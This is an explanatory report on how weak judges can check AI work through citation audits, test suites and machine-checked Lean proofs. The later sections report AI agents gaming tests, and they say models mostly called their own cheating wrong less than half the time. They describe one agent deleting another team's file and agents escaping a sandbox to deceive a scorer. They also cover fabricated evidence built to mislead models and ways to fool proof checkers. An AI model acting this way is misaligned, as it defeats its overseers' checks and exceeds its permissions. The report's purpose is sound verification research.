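Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 do equally well on quotation matching, but GPT-5.4's quotations fully support about twice as many of its claims. Claude's quotations didn't fully support 401 of its claims, but they partly supported 399 of these, most of which added a detail that the quotation didn't contain. Claude also wrote longer sentences, which are harder to support in full, but it did worse than GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length.

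For the last column, the judge model looked for evidence of the missing details in everything the answering model had read. It usually found some, which suggests that the models mostly quoted too little and seldom invented facts. Most models improved when the researchers told them explicitly that their quotations must support every point, but a gap remained. The guidelines contained answers to all the questions, so models could do worse on questions the guidelines don't answer.

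Agents that search the open web have a harder task. Onweller and colleagues audited 14 models working as such agents. Among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on the right topic. But the cited pages supported the specific facts only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. The researchers call this measure factual accuracy, but it measures support, because their judge compares each claim only with its cited page. A reader who clicks a few links and finds relevant pages may trust such a report far more than they should.

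More searching lowered the support rate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links stayed relevant. The researchers suggest that models mix up which fact came from which page when they have to combine many sources.

Hirsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in three open-source research systems whose AI agents pass information to one another. On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, the agent that summarised several search results at once made mistakes in 62.0% of sampled sentences. The comparable agent in MS-Agent summarised one page at a time and made mistakes in 0.9%. The two agents also run on different models, so the number of pages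 may not explain the whole difference.

The agent that writes the final report introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports. About 30% of that agent's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. TrajectoryKit's errors were more serious, because 95% of them were unsupported statements. Its final agent often made up a precise statistic and attributed it to a source.

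Hirsch and colleagues then tried replacing AI-Q's internal notes with extracts from the sources and, separately, telling its final agent not to use information without a citation. On 50 tasks, each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, but every figure had a standard error of three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller.

### How often automated judges agree with people

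All of these audits use a language model to decide whether a source supports a claim, because reading thousands of pages would take people too long. To test the model, researchers compare its verdicts with human ones. Some report simple agreement, and others report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

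| Audit | Judge model | Human comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,742 judgements on three grades | 56% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Experts judging the same claims | 69% for recall, 75% for precision |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | 50 sentences, six possible labels | 76%, kappa 0.62 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70 cases, two of the researchers | kappa 0.86 and 0.81 |
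| Seo and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 200 samples for each of five tasks | kappa 0.79 to 0.88 |

The table can't be used to rank the judges because the tasks and labels differ. It shows that a high score in one setting is weak evidence of a high score in another. Checking a short quotation against a single sentence is probably easier than checking a long page, which may explain some of the higher scores.

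Judges can be too lenient or too strict. In the TREC comparison, GPT-4o found no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for human readers. Hwang and colleagues also found that their judge was more lenient than experts. But in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that a human annotator had accepted, probably because it applied a stricter rule about overstatement.

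Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 of the TREC pairs, and this person agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original human readers (kappa 0.07). When readers saw GPT-4o's verdict before deciding, their agreement with it rose from 56% to 72%. The model may have helped them notice things, or they may just have tended to go along with it.

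A judge's errors can partly cancel out in an average but still mislead someone who relies on a single verdict. Suppose the cited source supports 700 of 1,000 claims, and the judge has a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 5%. It accepts 665 supported claims and 60 unsupported ones, so the measured support rate is 72.5%, close to the true 70%. Yet one in twelve of the claims it accepts is unsupported. Such a judge may be good enough to compare two systems, but it isn't a trusted check on any particular claim. These studies tested the judges on ordinary answers, so the false acceptance rate could be much higher for a system trained to satisfy the judge.

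### Trusting the source

Even a perfect check of whether a source supports a claim would not show that the source is reliable. GopherCite, for example, used the documents Google Search returned without filtering out untrustworthy ones.

Seo and colleagues tried to measure source quality separately. They collected ten models' answers to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and obtained 761,495 checkable citations. Their judge model rated how faithfully each sentence reflected its source. It also classified the type of source and the subject of the question, and they scored the suitability of each combination using a table that experts had reviewed. A personal blog might suit a question about cooking but not one about medicine.

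The answers misrepresented the source in 30.6% of citations, and 27.1% of citations used an unsuitable type of source. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations and used unsuitable ones in 8.0%. For a Claude Haiku model, the figures were 12.3% and 30.1%. An audit that checked only whether sources support the claims would rank the Claude Haiku model far above GPT-5 and miss that the Claude Haiku model used unsuitable sources more often.

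These suitability scores don't show whether a particular page is right, because a government website can contain an error and an expert's blog can be correct. To check the page itself, a judge would need independent evidence, which also comes from sources the judge has to trust.

### Evidence made to deceive

A dishonest party can exploit this trust by inventing evidence. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested how much this affects language models. They had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into false claims, and then write supporting evidence such as expert statements and leaked reports. GPT-4.1 played three roles in producing the evidence:

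- A planner wrote the first drafts.
- A reviewer looked for conflicts with well-known facts.
- A refiner rewrote the evidence to remove those conflicts while keeping the false message.

The reviewer and refiner could repeat their steps for several rounds. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. Across the 4,800 test cases, the fabricated evidence raised belief in the false claims by an average of 93.0%. For the claims that were hardest to detect, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence, 3.57 with evidence from one round of refinement and 3.91 after three rounds. With evidence from an earlier method that lacked this refinement, its average rating was 1.72, slightly lower than with no evidence.

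Some increase is reasonable, because apparent evidence usually should make a reader more confident in a claim. But the models had no way to look up the supposed experts or reports. An existence check would catch a citation to a document that was never published. It wouldn't help if someone published the fabrication on a real website, or if the evidence was an anonymous leak that nobody could trace, and in both cases the text could fully support the claim.

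Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having another model warn the reader that the evidence might be meant to deceive. The warning is a model's opinion, so it can miss deception or cast doubt on honest evidence.

### Debates about retrieved evidence

Some fact-checking systems use debate to weigh conflicting sources. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two debaters collect their own evidence as they argue. One searches a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. Each retrieves three documents per query and decides whether the claim is right. Each debater can change its query and search again after reading its opponent's answer.

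The system then scores every answer in two ways. For *faithfulness*, a language model breaks the answer into statements and decides whether the retrieved documents support each one:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

For *answer relevance*, a model writes questions that the answer could be answering, and a program measures how similar they are to the original question. The debate ends if the debaters agree and their scores are high enough. If that hasn't happened by the end of the last round, a judge model reads the debate and the scores and gives a verdict.

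Only the simplest steps in Tool-MAD are trusted checks. The software fetches the documents, so a debater can't invent them, and it does the arithmetic and compares scores with the thresholds. A language model decides what to search for, how to split an answer into statements, whether a document supports each one, and who is right. The faithfulness score, though it is a number, is calculated from the model's verdicts. It also compares each answer only with documents that the same debater retrieved, so a debater that accurately summarised a false web page would get a perfect score.

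On four fact-checking datasets, Tool-MAD improved accuracy by up to 5.5% over an earlier debate system that gathered its evidence before the debate. Tool-MAD also gives each debater a different search tool and uses the scores, so the improvement may not come only from searching during the debate.

DebateCV, a system by He and colleagues, collects the evidence before the debate starts. Both debaters receive the same documents and argue for opposite verdicts, so each has a reason to point out newer or stronger evidence that the other ignored. A moderator model summarises each round, decides when to stop and gives the verdict. No program compares the debaters' citations with the documents, so the moderator has to catch any misquotation.

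Before training, the moderator often said that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting even when it clearly settled the question. He et al. therefore trained it on 3,068 generated debates with known answers. For the 936 debates in which the untrained moderator had reached the wrong verdict, GPT-4o wrote a new justification for the correct one. The resulting system was 2.6% to 5.8% more accurate than earlier methods that didn't use debate, depending on the quality of the evidence.

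## Checking answers by running code

Running a program produces an output that anyone with the same files can try to reproduce, whereas a citation audit ends with a reader's opinion about what a passage supports. The output establishes only that this program gave this result on these inputs in this environment.

The environment, meaning the machine and other software a program relies on, can change a verdict by itself. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran tests on code written by AI agents. When they rebuilt the software environment, 16 verdicts (0.83%) changed, even though each verdict was the majority result of three runs. On a selected group of tasks, they also tried an environment with only the libraries the reference solution needed. Working solutions from four models failed there but passed once the libraries they needed were available.

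### Setting up the test

A judge who wants to rely on a test result needs control over how it comes about:

1. Write down what the program must do, and which inputs it must handle, before anyone submits a solution.
2. Have someone other than the program's author write the tests.
3. Hide some of the tests from the author.
4. Run the program on a machine that the author can't alter.
5. Give the judge the raw result, including the inputs, the outputs and any errors.

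Without the first step, the losing party can claim afterwards that the failing input was never meant to count. The second step matters because an author who misreads the task will probably write tests that repeat the misreading.

*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, follows much of this procedure. The AI agent and the program that scores it run in separate *sandboxes*, closed environments with restricted outside access. While it works, the agent can submit changes to the code, and gets back only a short message and a score on development tests. At the end, the agent picks one submission as final, and the scoring program runs it on hidden tests.

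The raw result matters because "all tests passed" can mean that no test ran. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reused the test code that Jin and Chen had released for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The code defined the tests but never called them. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had to drop 35 tasks from another benchmark because that benchmark's software counted skipped tests as passes.

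### Refuting a program with one input

A program is correct only if it works on every input it is supposed to handle, so one input on which it fails shows that it is incorrect. Farrag gives an example from QuixBugs, a collection of short buggy programs, in which the program should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A Claude Haiku model traced what the program does with 35 and 21. It calls itself with 14 and 21 repeatedly and never reaches the answer, 7. A judge can confirm this with one run. The program gives the right answer whenever the second number is 0, so it would pass a test suite that tried only such pairs.

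A weak judge can settle a dispute between two stronger parties by running code. Suppose one AI system submits a program of 2,000 lines and another says that it is wrong. The judge can't follow either side's reasoning, but can require the critic to name an input and then run the program on it. This takes seconds, even though finding the input may take great skill. Elasky and colleagues observed that counterexample inputs gave their judges concrete grounds for rejecting wrong programs. If the program handles the critic's input correctly, the judge can dismiss the objection, however persuasive it sounded. If the critic can't name any input, the judge learns only that this critic found no fault, which is weak evidence that the program is correct unless the critic has a record of finding faults when they exist.

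The judge also has to trust the expected output. A crash shows that something is wrong even if the judge doesn't know the right answer. But suppose a corrected version returns 7 and the critic insists that the answer is 14. The judge can reject the critic's answer by division, because 14 doesn't divide 35. Many problems allow a simple test like this. A few lines of code can confirm that a list is in order and still contains the original items, whatever method the program used to sort it.

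For other problems, the judge needs a reference, such as a worked example in the task description or a slow but simple program that computes the right answer. References can be wrong. Farrag found one reference program with the same defect as the program it was supposed to check. In two tasks from HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, an example in the task contradicted the benchmark's expected value. If opposing parties agree on the expected output before the run, the judge can usually accept it for that dispute, because the side it counts against has already agreed to it.

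Counterexamples can expose faults that a whole test suite misses. Farrag first ran the benchmark programs against the strongest public tests, then tried counterexamples on supposedly correct programs that AI reviewers had rejected. The counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the earlier audit, so many of the apparent false rejections had been right. Asking the reviewers for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict had appeared to raise their false rejection rate by 5.4 percentage points. With corrected labels, the increase was 2.2 points, from 3.7% to 5.9%.

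Some objections include a proposed fix but no failing input, and a program can test those too. Jin and Chen's filter runs the reviewer's fix and overturns the rejection if, for example, the fix fails the tests or behaves just like the original code. In Farrag's replication with hidden tests, the filter overturned 62 of 195 false rejections.

### What a passed test suite is worth

Passing tests can't prove a program correct unless they cover every permitted input, and for most programs only a formal proof could do that. A pass is still evidence. Suppose that 40% of candidate programs are correct, and that the tests pass every correct program and 15% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 400 correct ones and 90 wrong ones pass:

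Pr(correct | pass) = 400 / (400 + 90) ≈ 82%

The pass has raised the judge's confidence from 40% to 82%. But this assumes that each program gets one try. Suppose instead that a system without a correct program may try 16 wrong ones and submit any that passes. If each has an independent 15% chance:

Pr(at least one passes) = 1 − 0.85¹⁶ ≈ 93%

The system now finds a wrong program that passes the tests on about 555 of the 600 tasks where it has no correct one. The judge sees about 955 passing programs, of which 400 are correct, so it can be about 42% confident that a passing program is correct. That is barely more than before it ran any code, although the tests are the same.

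This can happen without any dishonesty. A developer who keeps revising a program until it passes the tests selects for errors the tests miss, and so does a training process that rewards passing programs.

A test suite that catches a mistake will usually catch small variations on it, so repeated attempts to pass the suite are not independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a measurement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source software. An automated attacker looked for code changes, or *patches*, that were wrong but still passed the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. Independent attempts would have reached 33% after only two, so repetition helped less than the simple formula predicts. Still, tests that let through a deliberately wrong patch on more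 than a quarter of the sampled tasks are a poor check on a system that is trying to pass them.

A second set of hidden tests can restore much of the lost confidence. If the judge runs each of the 955 programs once on a new suite that also passes 15% of wrong programs, about 83 of the 555 wrong ones pass, and confidence returns to about 83%. This works only if the new tests have different gaps from the old ones. A judge who lets the system keep trying against the new suite will lose the benefit.

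### How many accepted programs are wrong

SWE-bench counts an issue as solved if the patch passes the test files that human developers changed when they fixed the issue, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). The developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, so some incorrect patches may also pass.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Of these patches, 2,184, or about 20%, failed the new tests. In one task, a patch had to convert passwords to text before using them. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

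*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar gap in the tests for seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The issue concerned missing values in two inputs, x and y, but the test covered only the case where both had missing values. An incorrect patch from an IBM agent passed.

Stronger tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that, on inspection, only about half of the programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed extended ones were wrong. The true share of wrong patches in *SWE-ABS* could therefore be lower than 20%. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) found two kinds of error in the tests for LLVM, software that turns source code into efficient machine instructions. Some tests required an exact pattern in the output and rejected valid optimisations written another way, while others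 passed patches that made performance worse.

### Tests written by AI systems

Writing good tests takes skilled people a long time, which is a reason to have models write them. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 agent tasks, such as calling the right software tools or fixing a bug. The models saw the task but not the reference solution. The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

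Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. In the records that the researchers analysed in detail, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task.

For a task involving a customer's credit card, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that permitted only the operations on a list. The list left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so the checker rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested its checker, but its trial solution left out the same lookup, and it never confirmed that any complete solution could pass. Before using a checker, a judge should run it on at least one solution known to be correct, and on others that reach the same result differently.

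### Passing the tests without doing the task

Many wrong patches that pass a weak test are ordinary mistakes rather than *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a good score by exploiting the scoring procedure without doing the intended task. When a fix is superficial, it is not always clear which of the two it is.

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) found such fixes in work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents had to repair crashes, and the check was whether the crash still occurred. Some patches exited the function early so the program never reached the point of failure. Others replaced an error with a normal-looking value, and others stopped the crash but left other parts of the program in an inconsistent state.

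Agents also find answers they were supposed to work out themselves. The US standards agency NIST calls this *solution contamination* and reports it on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified. People reviewed each successful case NIST lists, but the software that searched the agents' records may have missed others.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of AI models' hacking ability, counting any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. None of the five models had instructions to cheat, but all did so at least once, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, so a judge evidently can't rely on asking a system whether it cheated. The institute used a language model to find the cases and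 treats its rates as lower bounds.

The rates vary greatly from model to model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward hacking test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from across the range:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
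|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The test counts tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent told to free space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. These are ordinary agent tasks, not only programming, so the figures aren't false acceptance rates for any test suite. The uncertainty is also large. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is too wide to separate it from its neighbours in the table, though not from the models at the bottom. An error rate measured on one model's programs may be far too low for another's.

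### Defences and what they cost

Each defence makes one kind of failure harder and imposes some cost on honest work:

| Defence | Failure it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More tests, with more varied inputs | Gaps in coverage | Labour, and more correct programs rejected by faulty tests |
| Hidden final tests | Fitting a program to known tests | Less feedback for honest authors, and new tests needed after a leak |
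| One final submission | Selection by repeated tries | An honest author can fail through a small slip |
| Separate sandboxes without internet access | Tampering and looking up solutions | More equipment, and no access to useful documentation |
| Planted shortcuts that software can detect | Cheating that nobody notices | Finds only the kinds that somebody planted |
| A model that reads the agent's activity log | Unexpected kinds of cheating | Missed cases, false alarms and human review |

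*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses planted shortcuts to count cheating on command-line tasks without a human or model judge. It also tests whether warnings in the instructions reduce cheating, including kinds the warnings don't mention.

Isolation is the most important of these defences when the system is very capable, because a result from a machine that the system controls isn't evidence. But isolation can fail, as in a July 2026 incident Faisal describes, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

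### Model judges that can run code

A language model acting as judge can read a program and give an opinion, or it can run the program and use the output. Reading alone used to work badly. The models in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) judged the correctness of Python programs with about 56% accuracy. Newer models do far better on short programs. In Farrag's November 2026 study, six models judging by reading alone accepted only about 1% of buggy programs. These results don't extend to every kind of code. Farrag cites a 2026 benchmark by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

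Direct access to the result helps most when the judge would otherwise have to infer it. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of deciding whether an agent had completed a task on a computer. A program that read the application's state agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model that looked at the agent's log and screenshots agreed on 95.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave model judges web search and code execution. They built 310 pairs of answers to hard programming problems, each with a correct solution and a wrong one written by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges did worse than guessing, probably because they preferred the style of the GPT-4 answers. With code execution, a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge's accuracy rose from 31% to 71%, and that of a judge with a more elaborate prompt from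 38% to 72%.

Tools did not help on every task. On a set of hard arithmetic word problems, the judges with tools scored only about 56%, and the elaborate prompt without tools did better. On easy programming problems, where judges already scored above 97%, adding tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%. The researchers read 30 of the errors that judges made with tools. In 9, the system had picked the wrong tool, and in 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

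In this design, a separate model wrote the tests, ran them and passed its conclusion to the final judge, which did not see the raw output. The judge therefore relied on that model's choice of tests and reading of the results, as well as on the execution.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether judges can learn to use code execution better. Their judges write and run their own code before choosing the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy on two sets of such choices, one covering mathematics, science, code and instruction following, and the other only code:

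| Judge | Mixed tasks: no tool | With tool | Trained with tool | Code: no tool | With tool | Trained with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4% | 60.8% | 76.3% | 34.5% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.8% | 78.0% | not tested | 66.5% | 66.3% | not tested |

Giving the small Qwen models a code execution tool without training barely helped them on mixed tasks and made them worse at judging code. Training produced large gains. Some of the improvement could have come from practice at judging, so the researchers also trained judges on the same data with execution switched off. The judges with the tool did better on reasoning and instruction following, while those without it did slightly better on chat and safety questions, where there is usually nothing to run.

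In one example, a user asked for a letter written entirely in capitals that used O at least 40 times. The trained judge wrote a few lines of code, which counted 58 Os in the first answer and 60 in the second and showed that the second wasn't all in capitals, so the judge correctly chose the first. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted without running code, got 23 and 20, and chose the second.

A judge can also use ready-made checks. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour, 2026) has a model write many small checking programs, then searches for a small set whose combined verdict best matches known labels. Giving models this set as a tool raised their accuracy by up to 17 points. The search needs answers with trustworthy labels, which may not exist for questions that people can't answer.

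Running code can help the system that wrote it much less than it helps a weak judge. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), the Claude Code agent fixed 64% of issues when it could run programs freely and 63% when it couldn't run any, and it used 56% fewer tokens in the second case. An agent that skilled can predict most of what a run would show, which a weak judge can't do.

Judges don't always use test results when they have them. Farrag describes two 2026 studies with different outcomes. Guo and colleagues gave six model reviewers the official test results for an agent's patches in place of unchecked evidence. Five of the six then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. Zhan and colleagues simply told two model judges that all the tests had passed, and found no significant effect on their judgements.

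## Checking formal proofs by machine

A proof covers every case at once, unlike a test suite, but a weak judge has difficulty telling whether the proof is right. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use software called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. Theorems with formal proofs include the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem.

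### Finding a proof and checking it

Suppose a user of a proof assistant wants to show that the sum of two even numbers is even. The user first states in the assistant's formal language that if a = 2j and b = 2k for whole numbers j and k, then a + b = 2m for some whole number m. The proof then needs a value for m, which is j + k, and a law of arithmetic which shows that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). These can come from a person, an AI system or *tactics*, which are small programs that attempt routine steps.

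Wherever the idea came from, the assistant turns it into a complete record of the argument, including the value of m and the law used at each step. The kernel reads this record and confirms that every step follows from a short list of rules. In the example, it substitutes j + k for m and checks that the law gives the required equation. The kernel doesn't search for proofs, so it can be much smaller than the programs that do.

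If a buggy tactic or an AI model puts an invalid step in the record, the kernel rejects it. The judge therefore has to trust the kernel and understand the theorem's statement, but doesn't have to read the proof or know who wrote it. This makes proof checking unusually helpful when the judge is less able than the model being checked. A kernel without bugs will reject every attempt to prove a false theorem, whereas a wrong program can get past a test suite after repeated attempts.

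Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, took this division of labour to an extreme. In five weeks, Hickey directed AI agents that produced a verified compiler and a processor design, and no person reviewed the proofs. Humans only had to check whether the proof passed and whether its statement was the intended one. This was a single project run by a specialist in formal methods, so it shows that the approach is possible but not how well others would do.

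### Why a file that compiles may prove nothing

A Lean file can compile without proving what its author says it proves. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes three common failures in AI-written proofs. The file may contain `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts where a proof is missing. It may add an axiom that assumes the result. Or it may prove a theorem that only resembles the intended one. Lean is also a programming language, so a file can run its own code during compilation, and that code can add statements that the kernel never checked.

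Proofs sometimes bypass proper checking without any plan to cheat. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that made a search tool report success without a proper kernel check. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, says such code is an important signal, but that readers need to run some tests first if an AI system wrote it. As of mid-November, nobody had run such tests systematically for OpenAI's papers.

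### How Comparator checks a submission

Comparator is a tool for checking Lean proofs from people or systems that may be trying to cheat. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, maintains it. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used it to test AI models on 68 open conjectures from the collection of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Nobody knew the answers, so the researchers had no answer key and relied on Comparator to recognise a solution. The procedure works like this:

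1. The researchers write the conjecture in Lean without a proof. This is the trusted statement.
2. The AI model works on a proof in a closed environment without network access. Only the text of its submission leaves that environment.
3. In a second closed environment with a clean copy of Lean, Comparator compiles the trusted statement and the submission separately. Each runs in a sandbox, so code hidden in the submission can't change the verdict.
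4. Comparator checks that the submission proves the identical statement, and that every definition the statement depends on is identical too.
5. It lists the axioms that the proof uses and rejects any that the researchers haven't permitted. They permit only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean treats `sorry` as an axiom, so a proof with a gap fails here.
6. It sends the whole submission through the kernel from the beginning, ignoring anything the model's own copy of Lean reported.

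The definitions matter in the fourth step because a submission could keep the exact wording of a theorem about prime numbers but redefine "prime" so that the theorem becomes trivial.

Comparator is easier to fool when a task asks the solver to supply a definition as well as a proof. Lean's *Comparator* documentation gives the example of a task that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. Instead of "true" or "false", the solver could answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself, then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The submission would pass without answering the question, so the documentation calls for a further check, possibly by a person. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid the problem by fixing each conjecture in advance and accepting only a proof of it or of its negation. For the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, whose answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, they wrote three conjectures,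 one for each value.

With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures and four other models resolved none. Further attempts, many with larger budgets, brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. One of the five results disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that the proofs are correct, although mathematicians have not yet fully understood them.

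A failed attempt is much less informative. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument uses standard results missing from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. The researchers therefore think their scores may substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability. In the terms used earlier, the check is strong on soundness and weaker on completeness.

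Comparator is also slow. Xin and colleagues ran 1,000 requests through Comparator and through their own lighter check, which was 99 times faster at the median. The lighter check looks for placeholders, forbidden axioms and changed statements, but it doesn't run the proof through the kernel again, so it can miss statements that malicious code inserted. The extra speed is useful when a training run has to check thousands of proofs at every step, but a model can also learn to exploit a loophole during training.

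### What the judge still has to trust

Adamczewski and Bloom list the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox as the parts that remain trusted. The Comparator documentation adds the operating system, the hardware and any files the trusted statement imports. It also warns against compiling the submission on the same machine beforehand, because hidden code could then alter the trusted statement. The judge also has to assume that the permitted axioms don't contradict one another.

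Most of these are general-purpose tools, so the work of securing them benefits every later proof. But each new question needs its own trusted statement, and no program can confirm that the statement means what the judge thinks it means.

### Whether the statement is the right one

The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading Lean version that replaced an exact equation with a subtraction. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20 because 6 − 20 is 0. An online version of Comparator accepted a proof of this version, which passed all six kernel checks. Karazoupis then tested 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic and found that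 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for every one except 6.

Similar mistakes occur by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 versions of five widely used collections of Lean problems, containing about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the checkers also produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or vacuously true. These counts don't give an error rate, because the same problem may appear in several versions and many warnings are false alarms.

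Some statements were too weak. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for when the two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the question about equality. Another statement had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows, so its proof was trivial. Others were impossible to prove. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two models 20 problems with certified defects, neither model solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two.

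A formal statement that is too weak is more dangerous for a judge than one that is impossible to prove, because it leads to a valid proof of something other than the claim. An impossible statement leads to a false rejection, which at least prompts somebody to look again. An AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of Erdős problem 124 that was weaker than the question Erdős had in mind, and nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. An unexpectedly easy proof is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

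Even a careful formal statement can capture only one reading of an ambiguous question. Adamczewski and Bloom review an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of those problems. A fifth depended on the meaning of "density", which mathematicians define in several ways. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. For the other two problems, the agent settled only some of the parts or a variant. Counting accepted proofs would therefore give nine solved problems, more than twice the four that were clearly solved.

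### Ways to check a statement

Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the 68 statements in their benchmark from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. They produced the other 18 with an automatic translation pipeline, and Bloom, a mathematician who runs the main website on Erdős problems, compared each one with the original question. This kind of review is practical because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. They don't report how many translations Bloom had to correct, so the example gives little evidence about the error rate of either the pipeline or the reviewer. Most judges also won't have access to such an expert.

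Language models can help a human reviewer decide where to look. On a set of 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A reviewer who followed up every warning would find about three false alarms for each real error.

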